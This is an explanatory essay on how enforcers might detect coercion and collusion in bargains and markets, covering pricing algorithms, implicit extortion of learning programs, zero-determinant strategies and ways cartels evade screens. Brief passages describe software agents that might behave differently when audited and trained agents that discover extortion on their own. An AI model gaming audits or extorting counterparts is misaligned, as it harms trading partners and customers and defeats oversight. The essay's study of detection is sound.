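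By this measure, women's wages rose from 94.5% to 98.1% of men's. That change accounts for about 9% of the fall in admissions, after an adjustment for the general decline in hospital stays. In the years with daily records, the effect appeared only at weekends, which counts against the idea that women with jobs were safer just because they spent less time at home.

These records cover injuries and wages but not threats or household bargains, and they include assaults by people other than partners. The wages changed what women could get by leaving but did not directly change what men could do to them, so the comparison is again about alternatives.

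A change in alternatives can even provoke new coercion. *Domestic Abuse*, a theoretical paper, explains why a man might use violence to keep his partner from taking a job or working longer hours. In its model, narrowing the wage gap doesn't always reduce violence.

In *Economic policy and psychological violence*, a study of Spain's 2019 minimum-wage increase, reported partner violence rose by 40% after the reform, mainly through psychological abuse. Employment fell slightly among the women surveyed and rose among their partners, so the reform may have weakened the women's position, which would fit the bargaining theory. But among women with partners five years older, abuse rose even though the women's employment did not fall, so those men may have used abuse to keep control.

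The same could happen between firms, since a good outside offer to party 2 gives party 1 a new reason to threaten party 2. An enforcer who studies how contracts respond to outside offers would then measure the combined effect of the offers and the threats they provoke.

### What a convincing design needs

An event isolates a threat only if it changes what one party could do to the other after a refusal without changing what each would earn if they went their separate ways. This is an exclusion restriction like those of Chiappori and colleagues, applied to harm instead of alternatives. The guns in Aceh come close to meeting it, but divorce laws and wages do not.

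Both parties also have to know about the change. If party 2 hasn't heard about the fire, party 1 can keep threatening a price war it can no longer fight, and the contract will stay at 70–30.

The timing must be unrelated to the terms. The troops left Aceh because of a peace agreement, and bribes played no part in that decision. The divorce reforms are a less clear case, since Goodman-Bacon found that the states that most affect the estimate as reformers already had higher incomes and more men per woman in 1960 than the states that serve mainly as comparisons.

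The comparison group has to be unaffected by the event. North Sumatra is a poor comparison for Aceh, even though no troops left it, because the withdrawal from Aceh raised payments in North Sumatra. An enforcer who subtracted that rise would overstate how much the withdrawal lowered payments in Aceh.

The records should include failed talks. Some victims accept deals they would have refused without the threat. Once the threat is gone, those talks fail and the deals disappear from the records, so the average terms improve even if the remaining contracts stay the same.

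### Could an enforcer run the experiment itself?

An enforcer could remove the threat on purpose instead of waiting for a fire. For a random selection of contracts, it might promise to compensate party 2 in full for any price war that follows a refusal. Party 1 would then have no reason to threaten a price war in those contracts, and the firms would still earn 20 and 10 if they parted peacefully.

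Suppose each of the 10,000 pairs signs 50 contracts and the promise covers 25 of them. The enforcer compares a pair's covered contracts with its uncovered ones. Patience, skill and alternatives are the same in both groups, so they cancel out. Even if all the remaining variation is noise that is independent from one contract to the next, with a standard deviation of 10, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of only 2.8 points. With a cutoff of 10 points, the enforcer would catch about 96 of the 100 coerced pairs and flag about two innocent ones.

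With only one contract per pair, the experiment could show little more than whether coercion occurs in the market. If the promise covered half of the pairs and 1% of all pairs were coerced, the average split would differ by 0.15 points between the covered and uncovered pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the enforcer would need about 110,000 pairs, and it still wouldn't know which ones to investigate.

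Software agents may trade with each other thousands of times, whereas two firms rarely sign 50 joint ventures. The operator of the agents' marketplace could also block a harmful action at random, such as cancelling a partner's unrelated orders. Blocking the action would be simpler than paying compensation. A public authority would find it harder to justify leaving some victims unprotected. If it can't protect everyone at once, it could extend protection in random order and compare those already covered with those still waiting.

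The experiment can find only threats that the enforcer has thought of. A promise to cover losses from a price war does not protect a manager who fears the release of an embarrassing document, so it would not change that manager's contracts. Compensation also gives party 2 a reason to call ordinary competition a price war. And a coercer that knows which contracts are covered can change its behaviour to spoil the comparison.

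Publicity can also disturb such a study. Olken and Barron released early results at a press conference in April 2006, and this was the provincial newspaper's lead story for four days. About two weeks later the police cracked down, and the number of checkpoints in Aceh fell by more than a quarter while the surveyors were still collecting data.

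## What do pricing algorithms show about outcomes and threats?

Researchers who study pricing software can examine its strategy directly, whereas the enforcers in the earlier sections had to guess at the strategy behind a deal. A *pricing algorithm* is a program that sets a seller's prices, often in response to what rivals charge. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2015 algorithms helped to price about a third of the roughly 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon's marketplace. When economists run such programs against each other in a model market, they know whether a threat is keeping the price high, and can check whether they could have inferred this from the price alone.

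### Undercutting as a punishment

Suppose two sellers have similar products that cost nothing to make, and each sells

1 − 0.75 × (its own price) + 0.5 × (its rival's price)

units in each period. This is the main example in Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*. If the sellers set their prices at the same moment and care only about today's profit, each charges 1.00 and earns 0.75. If they ran a perfect cartel, each would charge 2.00 and earn 1.

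At 2.00, though, either seller could cut its price to 1.33 and earn 1.33, leaving the other with 0.33. A threat can deter this. If each seller will permanently return to charging 1.00 once the other cuts its price, the seller that cut gains 0.33 once and then loses 0.25 in every later period. Sellers who care enough about the future will stay at 2.00. Neither carries out the punishment, and customers see only two high prices.

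Pricing by algorithms is related to bargaining over a split, but the sellers sign nothing, so there is no single moment when one of them refuses. Their prices also change the total they have to share, and most of the cost falls on customers, who have no part in the arrangement. The enforcer still faces much the same difficulty, because it sees an outcome and has to decide whether the threat of a punishment that never happened is keeping that outcome in place.

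*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes a common view among economists that prices stay above the competitive level only if sellers use threats or fail to maximise their profits. If that were right, an enforcer that knew the sellers were maximising their profits could infer a threat from a high price. Some experiments fit this view. For example, Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning programs learned to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own price, then gradually raising it back to a high level.

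### Near-monopoly prices without a threat

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that the inference from outcomes to threats fails. In their main model, two sellers compete over many rounds for a fixed amount of demand. The seller with the lower price gets all of it, and they share it if their prices are equal. Customers will pay up to 1, so a monopolist would charge 1. Prices move in small steps, and if the sellers competed for only one round, undercutting would push prices to within two steps of zero.

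The sellers choose algorithms in turn. The first commits to a *no-regret* algorithm, which in the long run earns at least about as much as the best fixed price in hindsight would have earned. Many standard learning programs have this property. The second seller then looks for a profitable way to price against the first seller's algorithm.

The paper defines a *non-responsive* algorithm as one whose prices don't depend on anything the other seller has done. For example, a seller might draw its price from the same probability distribution every round. The paper doesn't formally define a threat, but a non-responsive algorithm can't make one because it can't punish the other seller.

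The main theorem applies when one seller uses a no-regret algorithm and the second earns at least as much as it would by picking prices uniformly at random. The average price is then at least some fixed fraction of the monopoly price, however small the price steps are, and each seller earns a fixed fraction of the monopoly profit.

This can happen when one seller prices purely at random. If the second seller picks any price between 0 and 1 with equal chance, and the first charges p, the first makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. Those average earnings are highest at p = 0.5, so a no-regret algorithm settles on that price. The first seller then earns an average of 0.25 a round, and the second, which sells only when its price is below 0.5, earns 0.125. Customers pay 0.375 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price close to zero.

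A better lottery roughly doubles that price. Suppose the second seller charges at least p with probability 0.37/p, for every p between 0.37 and 1. The first seller earns 0.37 on average whichever price it picks in that range, and a tiny change to the lottery makes the first seller prefer the highest price. It then charges just under 1 and makes the sale in the 37% of rounds when the second seller charges 1. In the other rounds, the second seller makes the sale at a lower price. Each earns about 0.37 per round on average, and the average price is about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found this figure numerically, but their proofs guarantee only a much smaller fraction.

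If the first seller's algorithm has a somewhat stronger property, *no swap regret*, meaning it could not have gained by replacing every use of one price with some other price, then the pair of strategies is an equilibrium. Neither seller could do noticeably better with any other algorithm, including one that makes threats.

The same paper also describes a first seller that does use a threat. For about half of the game, it charges just under 1 and takes all the sales while the second seller has to charge 1 and wait, and then they swap roles. If the second seller cuts its price before the swap, the first charges the lowest possible price for the rest of the game. The second seller does best to wait its turn, so the punishment never happens and the price stays close to 1. An enforcer who knew only that prices were far above the competitive level couldn't tell this market from the one without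 threats. The round-by-round record would help, because the sellers take turns in the market with the threat, while one of them prices at random in the market without it.

If the second seller switched permanently to low prices, the first seller's learning algorithm would lower its price too, which is part of why high prices are profitable. But the algorithm would do so only because a lower price earns more against a low-priced rival. By the standard of selfish conduct, that response isn't a threat, just as going to the beach wasn't a threat by the hot-dog vendors who would go there anyway.

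The result also depends on which algorithm each seller uses. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices fall to the competitive level if both sellers use *mean-based* no-regret algorithms, a common type that rarely picks a price that has done clearly worse than another on average. Bichler and colleagues tested a range of learning algorithms and found that most of them also reached competitive prices. Prices stayed high only when there were few sellers and they all ran the same version of UCB or Q-learning. When sellers used different algorithms, prices quickly became competitive. So a high price is still some evidence of a threat, and how much depends on which algorithms the sellers use.

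### A price war that punishes nobody

Even an enforcer who watches prices over time could mistake a sudden bout of undercutting after a long calm for a punishment. In the model in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024), this pattern arises between two firms that care only about current profit, so no future punishment could influence them. The firms don't communicate, and neither knows the other's strategy.

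Each firm keeps estimating whether its rival's price moves in line with its own or doesn't respond to it. Small random shocks move the two prices independently. Occasionally, the shocks happen to push both prices the same way for long enough that each firm starts to think the other is following it.

A firm that expects its rival to follow a price increase expects to lose fewer sales by raising its price. In the market described above, a firm that expected its rival to match every change exactly would expect to sell 1 − 0.25p units at price p. Its best price would be 2.00, the cartel price. As both firms raise their prices, each sees the other's price rise with its own and becomes more confident that its rival is following. Prices climb rapidly to near the cartel level.

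At that point, the prices stop rising together, the apparent link between them fades, and the firms undercut each other until prices are competitive again. Cho and Williams point out that this looks like the price wars that punish cheating in standard theories of cartels, but in their model no firm has cheated or is punishing another. They conclude that coordinated price rises to collusive levels are not evidence of collusion without additional evidence, such as inside information about the algorithm.

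Plain statistical error can also raise prices. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) study firms that repeatedly estimate demand from their own prices and sales but leave out competitors' prices. They work out when this leads to prices above the competitive level.

### A fast firm and a slow one

In Brown and MacKay's model, a fast firm keeps the price high by threatening to punish a slow firm, without needing the slow firm's agreement. The slow firm cares only about its profit in the current period, so punishment in later periods would not deter it. The threat still works because the fast firm can punish it within the same period, before the slow firm can change its price again.

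The fast firm has two advantages, speed and commitment, each measured from 0 to 1. *Speed* is the fraction of each period that remains after the fast firm reacts to the slow firm's price. If the fast firm can change its price every 15 minutes and the slow firm only every hour, the fast firm's speed is 0.75. *Commitment* combines how likely the fast firm is to be stuck with its algorithm in the next period with how much it values future profit.

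The fast firm chooses a target price for each firm. The slow firm will go along with its target only if no other price would earn it more, so for every other price it could charge,

profit at the target ≥ (1 − speed) × profit before the fast firm reacts + speed × profit after it reacts.

The fast firm picks the most profitable pair of targets that meets this condition. The table shows the results for the market described above, with each advantage either absent or at its maximum.

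| Fast firm's advantages | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's profit | Slow firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary competition) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Speed only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Speed and commitment | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| Perfect cartel, for comparison | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Either advantage alone makes little difference, but with both, the fast firm earns 21% more than its share of a cartel's profit, and customers are worse off than they would be under the cartel.

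In the fourth row, the fast firm charges 1.93 as long as the slow firm charges 2.15. If the slow firm charges anything else, the fast firm instantly switches to (2 + the slow firm's price)/3. Suppose the slow firm cuts its price to 1.31. It would earn 1.29 if the fast firm stayed at 1.93, but the fast firm cuts its price to 1.10, so the slow firm earns only 0.75. The slow firm's best deviation earns 0.76, the same as charging 2.15.

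The fast firm needs commitment because it is also tempted to change its price. When the slow firm charges 2.15, the fast firm could charge 1.38 and earn about 1.44 instead of 1.21. If it could rewrite its algorithm at any moment, it would do so, and the slow firm would then have no reason to charge 2.15.

The fast firm earns 61% of the combined profit, so an enforcer who expected an even split would find a skew of 11 percentage points. But the skew depends on the fast firm's speed. With full commitment and a speed of about 0.4, the firms charge the same price and earn equal profits, although the threat of undercutting still keeps both prices higher. At lower speeds, the slow firm earns more than the fast one. An enforcer who looked for an uneven split would find nothing in the first case and suspect the wrong firm in the second.

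Brown and MacKay call this coercion, but that is debatable by the standards used so far. The slow firm earns 0.76, slightly more than under ordinary competition, so the customers lose. The punishment is just the fast firm's most profitable reply to whatever the slow firm charges. The fast firm departs from selfish conduct when it doesn't undercut a rival that charges 2.15, so its rule looks more like an offer to hold back than a threat to attack.

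A harsher punishment removes the doubt. Brown and MacKay also let the fast firm respond to a deviation by pricing at cost, which is zero here. The slow firm could then earn at most 0.33 by deviating, less than half the competitive profit of 0.75. The fast firm earns nothing at a price of zero, so it would charge that only to influence its rival. Prices and the fast firm's profit are even higher under this rule.

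The operator of an online marketplace can decide how often sellers may change their prices, but Brown and MacKay show that it may not want to use that power to prevent these outcomes. An operator that values customers' gains at least as much as sellers' profits would allow no seller an advantage in commitment or speed, while one that cares only about total profits would give one seller full commitment and a speed of about 0.8.

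### When a learner sets off the punishment

Brown and MacKay also consider a slow firm that, unlike the one above, doesn't understand the fast firm's rule and may not even know it has a rival. It tries a price, checks whether its profit rose or fell, and moves its price in whichever direction seems to raise profit. The fast firm uses a simpler rule and reacts by setting its price at a fixed fraction of the slow firm's.

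In one simulation, the fast firm has a speed of 0.7 and the slow firm starts below the competitive price. The fast firm begins each period at its target price, then cuts it after seeing the slow firm's price. The cut is smaller when the slow firm's price is higher, so the slow firm finds that it earns more by raising its price. After about 20 periods, its price reaches the target and the cuts stop. An enforcer with data from those 20 periods would see repeated punishments, but an enforcer with only later data would see two steady prices.

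The early data would also show how strongly the fast firm reacts. If it can react instantly, its best rule in this market is to charge about 92% of the slow firm's price, which means cutting its own price by 92 cents for every dollar the slow firm cuts. A firm maximising only its current profit would cut by 33 cents. An enforcer who knew the demand for both products could treat the difference as a sign that the fast firm was trying to influence its rival's pricing. Shifts in demand would help because they keep a learning firm's price moving, which keeps the reaction visible.

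The same thing can happen with plain demands for money. In *implicit extortion*, the extortionist never states a threat, but does some damage whenever the target fails to comply and waits for the target to learn from experience. An enforcer has no message to find, and the target may never realise that anyone is extorting it.

Suppose someone asks a learning program for $100 every day and launches a cyberattack whenever it doesn't pay. Each attack costs the extortionist $500 and the program's owner $150, so the program learns that paying is cheaper. But learning programs usually keep trying alternatives occasionally. If this one refuses to pay 10% of the time as part of that exploration, then over ten days the extortionist collects $900 on average, spends $500 on one attack, and keeps $400.

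So an extortionist that faces a learner has to carry out some of its threats, and those leave evidence. The amount of evidence depends on how often the learner explores. In this example, the extortionist loses money if the program refuses more than one request in six. If the program refuses only one in a hundred, the extortionist collects $9,900 for each attack, which costs it $500, and an enforcer has to search a hundred days of records to find one attack.

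One attack after one refusal could also be a coincidence. If unrelated attacks hit the owner on one day in ten, an attack would follow a single refusal by chance 10% of the time, and would follow each of three refusals only 0.1% of the time. At an exploration rate of 1%, the enforcer would need about 300 days of records to see three refusals.

Extortion costs the most at the beginning, when the target hasn't yet learned to pay and the extortionist has to attack after every refusal. The extortionist can avoid most of this cost by first rewarding payment, for instance by sending back $20 for every $10 it receives. Once the target is in the habit of paying, the extortionist can phase out the rewards and start attacking when the target refuses. The target's program responds to gaining a reward in the same way as to avoiding a loss. To an enforcer who looked at the first months, the extortionist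 would seem to be a generous trading partner.

### A strategy that fixes the ratio of gains

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a form of extortion that leaves a precise mathematical pattern. In this game, which repeats indefinitely, two players each choose to cooperate or defect in each round. Cooperating is like keeping a high price, and defecting is like undercutting. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

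Press and Dyson's extortioner cooperates with a probability that depends only on the outcome of the previous round. This probability is p₁ if both players cooperated, p₂ if only the extortioner did, p₃ if only the opponent did, and p₄ if neither did. The long-run frequencies of these four outcomes are v₁ to v₄, in the same order.

The extortioner cooperates in a fraction v₁ + v₂ of all rounds. Since its choice always follows from the round before, that fraction must also equal p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄. Subtracting one from the other gives

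(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0,

whatever the opponent does. The extortioner can now choose its probabilities so that the four coefficients are proportional to

(its own payoff − 1) − 3 × (the opponent's payoff − 1)

in each outcome. The equation then states that the long-run average of this quantity is zero, which means that

extortioner's average score − 1 = 3 × (opponent's average score − 1).

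Press and Dyson proved this with determinants, a tool from matrix algebra, and called such strategies *zero-determinant* strategies. The table shows their example, which uses a scaling factor of 1/26.

| Previous round | Payoffs (extortioner, opponent) | Quantity above | Coefficient | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | −4 | −4/26 | 85% |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0, 5 | −13 | −13/26 | 50% |
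| Only the opponent cooperated | 5, 0 | 7 | 7/26 | 27% |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The opponent can change both scores but not the relation between them. If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner averages 3.73 and the opponent 1.91. If it cooperates at random half the time, they average 2.56 and 1.52, and if it never cooperates, they average 1 each. So the opponent does best by always cooperating, even though two ordinary cooperators would get 3 each.

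If the disagreement point is (1, 1), the result of constant defection, the extortioner gets 75% of the surplus, whatever its size. An enforcer who saw that pattern could easily attribute it to a bargaining weight of 0.75, which a patient or skilful party might have without threatening anyone.

Even the pattern is visible only if the opponent varies its behaviour. If the opponent always cooperates, the result is a single pair of scores, 3.73 and 1.91, which many other strategies could also produce. An opponent that is still learning produces a series of pairs that fall along a straight line. In Press and Dyson's simulations, which used a ratio of 5 instead of 3, an opponent that kept making small changes to raise its own score always ended up giving the extortioner the maximum score of 3.94, while scoring 1.59 itself.

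An opponent that recognizes the extortion can refuse to cooperate, lowering both scores, in the hope that the extortioner will settle for a lower ratio. Press and Dyson note that this is pointless if the extortioner will not change its strategy. People do give in to such programs. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortionate programs imposed the linear relation on human players, and more than half of the programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given.

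An enforcer who suspected such a strategy would have to decide how closely the scores must fit the line. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the definition of extortion requires an exact algebraic relation between the probabilities of cooperating. A program that deviated slightly from that relation would not count as extortionate, even though its effect on the victim would be nearly the same.

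*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that agents trained with a method called M-FOS discovered zero-determinant extortion on their own. A firm could therefore be running an extortionate strategy that no one there chose or knows about.

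## How could a coercer disguise the split?

A coercer that knows how an enforcer screens contracts can change its behaviour to pass. It can take less on each deal, or take its gain in a form the enforcer doesn't measure. It can also prepare an innocent explanation for lopsided terms, or move the reference point before the talks begin. An enforcer choosing a test therefore has to consider how coercers will adapt to it.

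Inspectors of nuclear plants face a similar problem. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) models an operator who may be diverting nuclear material. At the end of each period, the inspector compares the amount that should be in the plant with the amount measured. The two rarely match exactly, even if the operator is honest, because measurements are imprecise. An operator who wants to divert a fixed total can take it all at once or a little at a time. If the inspector doesn't need to catch the diversion quickly, the best test is to add up the missing amounts over all the periods.

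An enforcer who averages 25 deals is already testing the total, because the average is the total divided by 25. A coercer that takes 10 points in ten of the deals and nothing in the rest has the same average as one that takes 4 points in every deal. A coercer can therefore lower its risk of detection only by taking less in total.

### Taking less on each deal

With only fresh noise, the average of 25 deals has a standard deviation of 2 points. If a coercer takes the full 15 points its threat is worth, the average will almost certainly exceed the cutoff of 7.5 points. If it takes only 4, the average exceeds the cutoff only when chance adds more than 3.5 points, which happens about 4% of the time.

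The last column of the table assumes that a flagged coercer loses everything it took and pays a fine of 375, the amount it could have taken without the test.

| Points taken per deal | Total over 25 deals | Chance of a flag | Expected gain after penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 375 | Nearly 100% | −375 |
| 7.5 | 187.5 | 50% | −94 |
| 6 | 150 | 23% | 31 |
| 4 | 100 | 4% | 81 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.3% | 49 |

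The coercer does best by taking about 4 points per deal. The enforcer then catches almost nobody, but the test still cuts the total take from 375 to about 100. Without a fine, the coercer would lose only what it had taken, so it would take nearly 6 points per deal and accept a one-in-five chance of being flagged.

The coercer can take less when the record is longer. With 100 deals, the standard deviation of the average falls to 1, so the enforcer can lower the cutoff to 3.75 without flagging more innocent pairs. At the same 4% risk, the coercer can then take only 2 points per deal, or 200 in total instead of 1,500.

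The enforcer may even want coercers to know the cutoff, because they will then take less from the start. A coercer that doesn't know it may take 15 points and be caught only after its partner has lost points in 25 deals. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) studies this kind of enforcer, an inspector who announces a strategy and commits to it.

But there can be a lot of coercion even when there are few flags. In a model by Martini (2005), a cartel avoids investigation and still earns extra profit by showing the authority that its collusion is moderate and will stay that way.

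The limit is also much weaker if the enforcer has to raise the cutoff to about 15 points because innocent pairs have lasting differences, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A coercer usually has a good idea of what it would have got honestly. If that is an average share, the only uncertainty left is the random variation in its own deals, which has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points after 25 deals. It can then take 12 of the possible 15 points per deal with a 4% chance of being flagged.

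If the enforcer keeps the cutoff at 7.5 anyway, honest firms will adapt to it too. A skilful firm that normally gets 10 points more than average has to give up 6 of them on every deal to cut its risk to 4%. Its partners gain from this, although the firm never threatened them.

### Taking the gain elsewhere

A coercer can leave the measured terms alone and take the gain through a separate deal. The two firms could sign their joint venture at 55–45 while party 2 agrees to pay 15 a year for advice it doesn't need from a company that party 1's owners also control. The real split is 70–30, but an enforcer who sees only the venture's contract will find no skew.

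Cartels have used similar methods. *Detecting Cartels* (2005), a survey of how economists look for price-fixing, describes a scheme in which the bidders at an auction first hold a private auction among themselves. The winner then bids the lowest price the seller will accept and pays each of the others an equal share of what it saved. The payments do not appear in the public record of the sale.

An enforcer can respond by counting everything that passes between the two firms and their affiliates. This works for money, but some concessions have no obvious price. Party 2 might drop a lawsuit or stay out of a market, and the enforcer would have to estimate what that was worth to party 1. *Cartels Diagnosed* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) also points out that colluding firms keep finding new methods. For example, *Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022) describes firms that signal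 their plans to competitors during earnings calls, where they have a legitimate reason to discuss strategy with investors.

### Preparing an innocent explanation

Suppose party 1 takes its gain in the contract and signs at 70–30. It could ask a friendly company for a letter offering it 70 a year to abandon party 2. A genuine offer of that size would explain the contract, and the letter is easy to write. A low interest rate is a better excuse because it is harder to fake, as a bank has to be willing to lend at that rate.

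*Detecting Cartels* similarly distinguishes between tests that a cartel can beat without losing profit and tests that it can beat only by giving some up. Under some assumptions, honest firms' bids are independent after accounting for their known costs, so any remaining correlation is suspicious. But the members of a cartel can work out what each of them would have bid honestly and then raise every bid by the same percentage. This keeps the bids independent without reducing the cartel's profit.

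Other disguises are expensive. The economists Porter and Zona studied dairies that bid high for school milk contracts near their plants, where they colluded, and low in more distant markets, where they competed. Competitive bids should rise with distance because delivery costs more. To imitate that pattern, the dairies would have had to bid lower near their plants and earn less on each contract they won, or bid higher in distant markets and win fewer contracts there.

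A coercer can copy the normal variation in an honest firm's terms without giving up any of its gain. If it adds 15 points to every split it would have reached honestly, its terms still rise and fall with interest rates as an honest firm's would. An enforcer that looked only for unusual variation would find nothing. But the coercer can't disguise its higher average without giving up some of its gain.

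If someone falsely claims that a software agent simply bargains well, replaying the negotiation with the same agents could expose the false claim, unless that agent behaves differently in a test. Chassang and Ortner raise this problem for audits of pricing algorithms. They compare it to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that reduced emissions during tests but not in normal use.

### Moving the reference point slowly

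If the enforcer uses last year's contract as the reference point, a coercer can raise its share a little at a time. Suppose the enforcer investigates any change of more than 3 points. Party 1 can go from 55 to 70 in five annual renewals of 3 points each. Over those five years it gains 45 points, instead of the 75 it would have gained by moving to 70 at once. After that it gets the full 15 extra points every year, and the enforcer's reference point is now 70.

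The enforcer could catch this by adding up the changes, as Avenhaus and Zamir's inspector does with missing material. But the enforcer would need a starting year in which nobody was making threats.

Harrington (2004), in *Cartel pricing dynamics in the presence of an antitrust authority*, explains why a cartel might behave this way. In his model, large price changes make buyers suspicious, and a detected cartel has to stop colluding and pay penalties. In the main numerical example, the competitive price is 20 and the monopoly price is 50. A rise of 7.5 in one period would make detection certain, so the cartel raises its price gradually. It stops at 37 because at higher prices its members would do better by cheating on one another.

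In another version, the price rises from 20 to more than 45 over ten periods and then falls by about a tenth of the increase. The longer the cartel operates, the more damages it would owe if caught, which makes membership less attractive compared with cheating. The cartel has to lower its price to keep its members from cheating.

*Detecting Cartels* reports that several cartels raised prices gradually, including those for citric acid, lysine, graphite electrodes and vitamin C. Gerlach and Nguyen (2019) study a different precaution, in which members raise prices one after another instead of together. They find that, under some conditions, staggered increases are easier to sustain than simultaneous ones when there is a risk of investigation.

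Gradual increases can also leave evidence. *Cartel pricing dynamics with cost variability and endogenous buyer detection* (Harrington and Chen, 2006) models a cartel whose price generally rises during the transition and responds relatively little to changes in cost. An honest seller's price would normally follow its costs more closely. *Detecting Cartels* argues that the transition may be the best time to catch a cartel, because the price starts well below where the cartel wants it and each period of imitating competition is expensive. By the same reasoning, an enforcer would learn more from the years in which party 1's share climbs from 55 to 70 than from the stable years that follow.

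### A screen that strengthens a cartel

A badly chosen test can strengthen collusion as well as miss it. Harrington found that a law against price-fixing can allow a cartel to eventually charge more, because the risk of penalties can discourage members from cheating. A member that cuts its price may draw attention to past collusion in which it took part.

*Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. Firms bid repeatedly for public contracts that cost them nothing to carry out. The lowest bid wins, and the buyer will pay at most 1. Suppose there are two firms, and each values a dollar in the next round at 40 cents today. If both always bid 1, each wins half the time and expects a total present value of about 0.83. But either firm could bid slightly less than 1, win the current contract for certain and earn almost 1 immediately. The cartel therefore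 collapses, and competition pushes the winning bid to zero.

Now suppose a regulator announces that it will review all bids up to some date and penalise both firms if the winning bid has jumped to a new level and stayed there. This is a common test for cartels, since a jump may show that one has formed or collapsed. The firms can now agree to bid 1 every time and to compete fiercely if anyone undercuts. If one does, the winning bid drops from 1 to zero, the regulator sees the break, and both firms pay the penalty. A large enough penalty, which the cartel could not have imposed by itself, deters both firms from undercutting.

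An enforcer of bargains could make the same mistake by investigating both parties whenever their terms change suddenly. If party 2 has been signing at 70–30 under a threat and then insists on 55–45, its resistance triggers an investigation. Party 1 can warn party 2 of this to add to the pressure to keep signing at 70–30.

Other common screens have a related weakness. One tests whether similar firms respond to their circumstances in the same way. Ortner and colleagues show that two cartel members can bid in opposite ways so that a third firm fails the test however it bids. The two members could use this to punish another member that cheats.

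### Tests that honest firms always pass

Ortner and colleagues solve this by using only *safe tests*, which *Data Driven Regulation* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2018) defined as tests that competitive bidders pass with probability one. The 2022 version allows a small error rate that shrinks to zero as the data accumulate. A firm counts as competitive if each of its bids is the most profitable one for that auction, given how the others behave. A safe test must pass such a firm in every economic environment the regulator considers possible, even if all its rivals are colluding.

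This definition removes the problem in the example. A firm that leaves the cartel can always bid competitively from then on and expect to pass, so the cartel can't use the regulator to punish it. Ortner and colleagues prove that as the data grow, safe tests create essentially no new ways to collude and place almost no burden on competitive firms. A regulator can also flag firms that fail any one of several safe tests, and the combined test is still safe. Or it can start with a familiar but unsafe screen and investigate only the firms that also fail a safe test.

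A safe test can also make collusion harder, as Ortner and colleagues show with a test for nearly tied bids. Suppose that preparing a bid costs at least 2% of the highest price the buyer will pay. A competitive firm would then bid only if it expected a margin of at least 2% when it won. Bidding half a percentage point less would reduce that margin by at most a quarter. If rivals often beat the firm by less than half a point, the cut would win it enough extra contracts to be worthwhile. So a competitive firm should lose that narrowly in at most a quarter of auctions.

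In the model, the most profitable cartel has both firms bid the maximum every time, so their bids are always tied and the cartel fails the test. To pass, the firms have to spread out their bids, so the winner must sometimes charge less, which lowers the cartel's profit. If the firms were only just patient enough to collude before, this loss makes the cartel collapse.

Cartels that survive adjust their bids and pass safe tests. Ortner and colleagues prove that in equilibrium, the chance that a firm fails a safe test falls to zero as the testing date moves further into the future. As with the coercer that takes only 4 points, passing doesn't show that the firms are innocent.

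Ortner and colleagues found signs of such adjustment in about 400 construction auctions held by the Japanese city of Tsuchiura between 2007 and 2009, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion. Almost no losing bid came very close to the winning one, and winning bids very close to the maximum price were also rare. Regulators often treat tightly clustered bids as suspicious, and this pattern is what one would expect if a cartel had told its members to avoid close bids. Ortner and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. Another study proposes that the gaps appear when a mediator coordinates the bids.

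The gaps are themselves suspicious. If nobody ever bids just above the winner, a competitive firm would raise its winning bid slightly, since it would still win. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) shows that extreme forms of this pattern are inconsistent with competition, whatever the firms know about each other. A cartel that avoids close bids to pass one safe test can therefore fail another.

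### What firms did when they learned about a test

Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, told suspected cartel members how the test worked. They studied Japanese government construction contracts, which go to the bidder with the highest ratio of quality to price, provided the price is below a secret maximum. When two honest bidders have almost the same score, which of them wins is close to random, so narrow winners and narrow losers should ask for the same price on average.

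In a rigged auction, bidders' prices can differ. If a cartel chooses a low-quality firm to win, the high-quality members have to ask for much higher prices to lose. Kawai and Nakabayashi tested more than 4,000 firms and picked out 240 whose bids looked clearly uncompetitive. In February 2019 they randomly selected groups of these firms that often bid together and sent letters to the 107 firms in those groups. Each letter explained the test and compared the firm's own results with those of a paving company involved in a known bid-rigging case.

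Before the letters, narrow losers in the group that received them asked for about 2% more than narrow winners. Afterwards the gap was 0.3%. In the group that received no letter, the gap fell from 1.9% to 1.4%. Chance alone would produce a difference this large between the groups about 5% of the time. A second test, which compared the scores of bidders with nearly equal prices, showed no clear effect.

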